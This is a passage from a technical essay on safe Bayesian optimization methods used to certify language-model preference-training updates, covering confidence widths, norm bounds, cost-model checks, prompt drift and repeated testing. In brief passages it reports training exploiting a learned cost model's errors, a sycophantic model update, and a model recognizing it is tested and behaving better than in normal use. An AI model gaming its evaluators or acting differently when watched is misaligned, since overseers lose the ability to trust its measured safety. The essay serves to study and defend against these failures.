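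If the model's intervals are too narrow, measurements will fall outside them too often. To check for this, the developer can record a 95% interval for each measurement before the trial, including measurement noise, and later count the misses. *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* (2026) treats coverage below 95% as a reason to recalibrate or widen the intervals before relying on any certificate. A well-calibrated model would miss seven or more of 50 predictions only about 1% of the time. Passing this check proves little, though, because the trials all lie inside the certified region and so don't test the intervals outside it, where the danger is.

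The remedy is to compute the width. Real-β-SafeOpt, also from *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, is ordinary SafeOpt with a half-width, in standard deviations, of

$$\beta_t=B+\frac{R}{\sqrt{\lambda}}\sqrt{\ln\det\Big(\mathbf I+\tfrac1\lambda\mathbf K_t\Big)+2\ln\frac1\delta}$$

Here $B$ is the RKHS norm bound, $R$ limits the spread of the noise, $\lambda$ is the noise variance assumed in the Gaussian process (here at most 1), and $\mathbf K_t$ holds the kernel values between the measured settings. The determinant grows with the information the trials have provided. Because the width starts at $B$, a function with a norm of 10 needs an interval of more than ten standard deviations on either side, compared with the usual two. With the correct bound, no run violated the constraint, but 30% never got started.

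A developer who can't accept that drawback may choose a fixed constant instead. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* notes that such constants can produce usefully "cautious" behavior. The developer can then claim only that the method is cautious, because a fixed constant comes with no stated probability of safety.

### Why measurements can't supply the norm bound

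Real-β-SafeOpt moves the difficulty to $B$. Infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of measurements, including curves that drop sharply between the measured settings. The data determine only the smallest norm that any of these curves can have. Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026), in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence*, therefore describe the norm computed from finite data as an underestimate in general. Without noise, the relation is

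$$\|f\|^2\;\ge\;\mathbf y^\top\mathbf K^{-1}\mathbf y$$

Suppose two neighboring policies have prior variance 1 and covariance 0.98. If both have a constraint margin of 0.3, the norm is at least 0.30. If the second policy's margin is −0.3 instead, the norm is at least 3.0. The search has to run an unsafe policy before anyone can see from the data that the bound should have been ten times as large. Sudden drops like this are plausible in language models, because refusals collapsed abruptly when Peng and colleagues moved chat models' weights.

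Choosing a very large bound to be safe doesn't work well either. Doubling the correct bound left 68% of runs in the table unable to start. Developers also have little basis for judging what counts as large, because there is no established method for estimating a system's RKHS norm from practical knowledge of it.

### Estimating, replacing or relaxing the bound

One response is to estimate the norm under an added assumption. *PACSBO* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2024) generates random functions that agree with the measurements and assumes that their average norm is at least as large as the true function's norm. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) instead assumes that the true norm is a random draw from the same distribution as the generated functions' norms. Its algorithm generates 1,000 functions and, with the paper's settings, can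 discard those with roughly the 80 largest norms. It then uses the largest remaining norm or a neural network's estimate, whichever is higher.

In a test on 200 functions with known norms, the estimate was too low for two, well within the permitted 10%. But the researchers built the test functions much like the artificial ones, so the test was unlikely to expose a false assumption. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can sample from the process that produced the real function. For a language model, the artificial functions would have to include drops as steep as those in the real function.

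Wenzel and colleagues' method has a firmer basis. They compute the smallest possible norm on denser and denser sets of points and extrapolate to the limit. The method needs noise-free measurements, a function somewhat smoother than the kernel requires, and safe access to the whole region. These conditions can hold in a simulator but not in preference training, where labels are noisy and a dense sample would include unsafe policies.

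LoSBO, short for Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimization, removes the norm from the safety argument altogether. It uses the same rule as its variant LoS-GP-UCB: after measuring a value $y$ at $x$, it certifies $x'$ if $y-E-L\,d(x,x')\ge h$, where $E$ is the largest possible measurement error and $L$ the Lipschitz constant. The proof takes one line:

$$f(x')\;\ge\;f(x)-L\,d(x,x')\;\ge\;y-E-L\,d(x,x')\;\ge\;h$$

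If $E$ and $L$ are valid, every trial is safe with certainty, even with a bad kernel. LoSBO performed best in the experiments, but no theorem shows that it will explore everything it safely could.

In those experiments, LoSBO used a Lipschitz constant computed from the known function, which no real user would have. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* suggests taking the constant from physical knowledge or detailed simulations. If two measurements taken a distance $d$ apart differ by more than $L\,d+2E$, then the Lipschitz constant $L$ or the noise bound $E$ is too small, but finding no such pair doesn't confirm that both are large enough.

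In preference training, $L=1$ is valid when costs lie between 0 and 1 and distances are measured in total variation. The obstacle is $E$, which the developer has to replace with a confidence bound at each stop, as with LoS-GP-UCB.

Online conformal methods drop assumptions about the constraint function and accept a set rate of violations. Zhang, Park and Simeone (2023), in *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction*, introduce SAFE-BOCP, which widens its intervals after a violation and narrows them again after safe trials. It tracks an excess

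$$\Delta_{t+1}=\Delta_t+\eta\,(\mathrm{err}_t-\alpha')$$

where $\mathrm{err}_t$ is 1 after a violation and 0 otherwise, $\eta$ is the speed of adjustment, and $\alpha'$ is slightly below the tolerated rate $\alpha$.

Suppose the developer tolerates violations in 10% of 100 trials and sets $\eta=2$, which makes $\alpha'$ about 0.086. If the excess starts at zero, the interval's width does too, so the search tries any setting whose estimate looks safe. One violation raises the excess to 1.83. Whenever the excess is 1 or more, the algorithm tries only seed settings. Five safe trials bring the excess down to 0.97, which gives a half-width of about 2.2 standard deviations, and exploration resumes. Because seed settings are always safe, there can't be more than ten violations, whatever the function is.

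When measurements are noisy, SAFE-BOCP also needs a known limit on how often large measurement errors occur. It then counts a trial as safe only if the measured margin exceeds a buffer, and the violation limit holds with a chosen probability.

In simulations with a wrong kernel, SafeOpt violated the constraint in more than 30% of trials for much of the run, while SAFE-BOCP stayed below its 30% target. With the correct kernel and norm bound, SafeOpt had no violations and reached nearly the same result. SAFE-BOCP is therefore useful where a failed trial does little damage, such as in a closed test environment. It doesn't limit how bad a violation is, and it can react only to violations it observes. Avery, da Silva and Jensen (2026) build on this method in *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* and warn that controlling the violation rate alone is not enough for most high-risk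 uses.

### A cost model that training exploits

In preference training, a confidence interval can be valid but describe the wrong quantity. If a learned cost model measures harm, the interval describes that model's score, which can differ from the actual harm. Training then favors responses whose harm the cost model underestimates, much as it exploits errors in a reward model. The sign of this problem is that cost scores improve while human judgments of the same responses don't.

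To check for this, developers can have people label a random sample of the candidate's own responses. Suppose the cost model scores 20,000 responses and marks 1% as failures, and people then label 2,000 of them:

| | People say failure | People say safe |
|---|---|---|
| Cost model says failure | 18 | 2 |
| Cost model says safe | 18 | 1,962 |

The model missed 18 failures and raised 2 false alarms, so it undercounted failures by 16 in 2,000, or 0.8 percentage points. The corrected failure rate is 1.8%, with a one-sided 95% upper bound of about 2.2%. The candidate therefore fails under a 2% ceiling, although it would pass on the model's scores alone, which give an upper bound of about 1.1%.

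A correction measured on an earlier policy's responses would miss new errors, because training has since moved the policy toward responses that the cost model misjudges. The developer needs new labels for each candidate and can then retrain the cost model on the cases it got wrong. The retrained model needs the same check, since training will push the next candidate toward whatever errors remain.

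### Prompts and annotators that change

A certificate also goes out of date when the mix of user prompts changes. The earlier candidate fails on 20% of self-harm prompts and 0.5% of all others. When self-harm prompts make up 3% of traffic, its overall failure rate is 1.09%, below a ceiling of 1.5%. If their share rises to 8%, the overall rate rises to 2.06%, above the ceiling, although the policy hasn't changed.

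SafeOpt handles such changes badly because it intersects each new interval with all the earlier ones, so lower bounds never fall and old certificates never expire. If a new interval doesn't overlap the earlier ones, at least one interval was wrong or the function has changed. The developer should then discard the old certificates and return to a policy that passes a new test.

A more direct check is to compare the topics in current traffic with those in the test set. Avery and colleagues correct for a difference by giving each old example the weight

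$$w(x)=\frac{P_{\text{now}}(x)}{P_{\text{then}}(x)}$$

In the example above, old self-harm prompts would get a weight of 2.67 and the others 0.95. After a sudden change, their method pauses the search and recalculates the weights. During gradual drift, it gives older data less weight and runs the baseline policy on every second trial to keep the comparison data current. Reweighting can't help with a topic missing from the old data. Separate limits for each category are more robust, since a category's failure rate doesn't depend on its share of traffic.

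Annotators' standards can also change because of turnover, new instructions or fatigue. The developer can detect this by including some old responses in every round. If annotators marked 30% of 1,000 repeated responses unsafe in one round and 24% in the next, the difference is about three standard errors, and because the responses are identical, the standard must have changed. The developer can restore the old instructions or have the current annotators relabel the seed policy's responses, and should not count the drop in unsafe labels as a safety improvement.

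### Harms that no constraint covers

A policy can meet every constraint and still become worse in a way nobody measured, as happened with the sycophantic GPT-4o update. Vague concerns from expert testers, like those OpenAI received before that launch, are worth investigating even when every score is good.

One useful check is to show reviewers responses from the old and new policies side by side, without saying which is which, and ask them to describe any differences. Reviewers who look only for listed harms are unlikely to report a new one. The check can still miss rare harms. A harm that occurs in 0.3% of responses has about a 5% chance of not appearing in a random sample of 1,000. Once reviewers find a harm, it needs its own constraint and labels. A cap on likelihood ratios can limit the growth of harms nobody has found yet.

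A model may also recognize that it is being tested and behave better than it would in normal use. Labeling a random sample of real conversations after release, with users' consent, helps with both this problem and unlisted harms.

### Twenty tests at 5% each

Repeated training means repeated testing. Suppose each test accepts an unsafe candidate at most 5% of the time. If 20 candidates are all just over the limit and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one wrong acceptance is

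$$1-0.95^{20}\approx 64\%$$

The real chance is lower if some candidates are safe or clearly unsafe, but the tests themselves promise nothing better. If the errors aren't independent, the chance could in principle reach 100%. Dividing the permitted error by the number of tests works in either case:

| Tests | Chance of a wrong acceptance at 5% each | Error per test for 5% in total | Labels per test, relative to a single test |
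|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 1 |
| 5 | up to 23% | 1% | 2.0 |
| 20 | up to 64% | 0.25% | 2.9 |
| 65 | up to 96% | 0.08% | 3.7 |

The last column shows how many more labels are needed to keep the confidence interval equally narrow. A test that is twenty times as strict needs only about three times as many labels.

If the number of rounds isn't known in advance, test number $k$ can use an error probability of $5\%/(k(k+1))$. These probabilities add up to at most 5% however long training continues. The first test gets 2.5% and the twentieth about 0.01%.

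SafeOpt's failure probability covers a whole search, while *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026) states its safety theorem for each iteration. Within a single test, each estimated quantity can also use up part of the permitted error. In an example from Avery and colleagues, estimating four quantities with a 1% error each reduces a 5% allowance to about 1%.

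Reusing the same held-out prompts can be much worse. Suppose a candidate fails on 50 of 2,000 test prompts, or 2.5%, when the ceiling is 2%. The developer trains on those 50 prompts, and the next candidate answers them correctly but is otherwise unchanged. It passes the test with no failures but still fails on about 2.5% of new prompts. The test's nominal error rate is 5%, but in this case it is almost certain to accept an unsafe policy.

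Hiding the failed prompts reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Suppose the developer learns only "pass" or "fail" and lets each result influence the next round of training. There are two possible next candidates after one test, four after two tests, and about a million over 20 tests. The prompts may be unrepresentative in a way that favors any one of these candidates, so the 5% allowed chance of error has to cover all of them, which leaves about 0.000005% per test. That takes about 3.6 times as many labels as 20 tests on fresh prompts. If the developer also sees exact scores, the number of possible candidates grows much faster.

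Reuse doesn't cause this harm if the developer fixes all 20 candidates before seeing any result, and 0.25% per test is then still enough. SafeOpt can also reuse its measurements throughout a search because its intervals have to hold for every setting and trial at once, which is partly why they are so wide.

When a test set has been overused, the failure rate on it is lower than on prompts nobody has used before. People have to label every candidate's responses anyway, so using fresh prompts adds little work. Once developers stop testing with the old prompts, they can add them to the training data.

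### Questions to ask about a claimed safe update

1. Did the developer certify the exact policy that users will get, including its system prompt and sampling settings?
2. Which harms had their own limits, and did the developer set the thresholds before seeing any scores?
3. Does the guarantee rule out violations or allow a certain rate of them?
4. How did the developer choose the width of the confidence intervals? A constant of 2 or 3 supports a claim of caution but not a stated probability of safety.
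5. What supports the norm bound, Lipschitz constant or noise limit, apart from the run that relied on it?
6. Did people label a random sample of this candidate's responses, and how often did they disagree with the cost model?
7. When did the developer collect the test prompts, and how does current traffic differ from them?
8. How many candidates did the developer test, including the rejected ones, and does the stated error rate cover all of those tests?
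9. Had anyone used the test prompts before, for training or for choosing between candidates?
10. Who looks for harms that no constraint covers, and which earlier policy can the developer restore if they find one?
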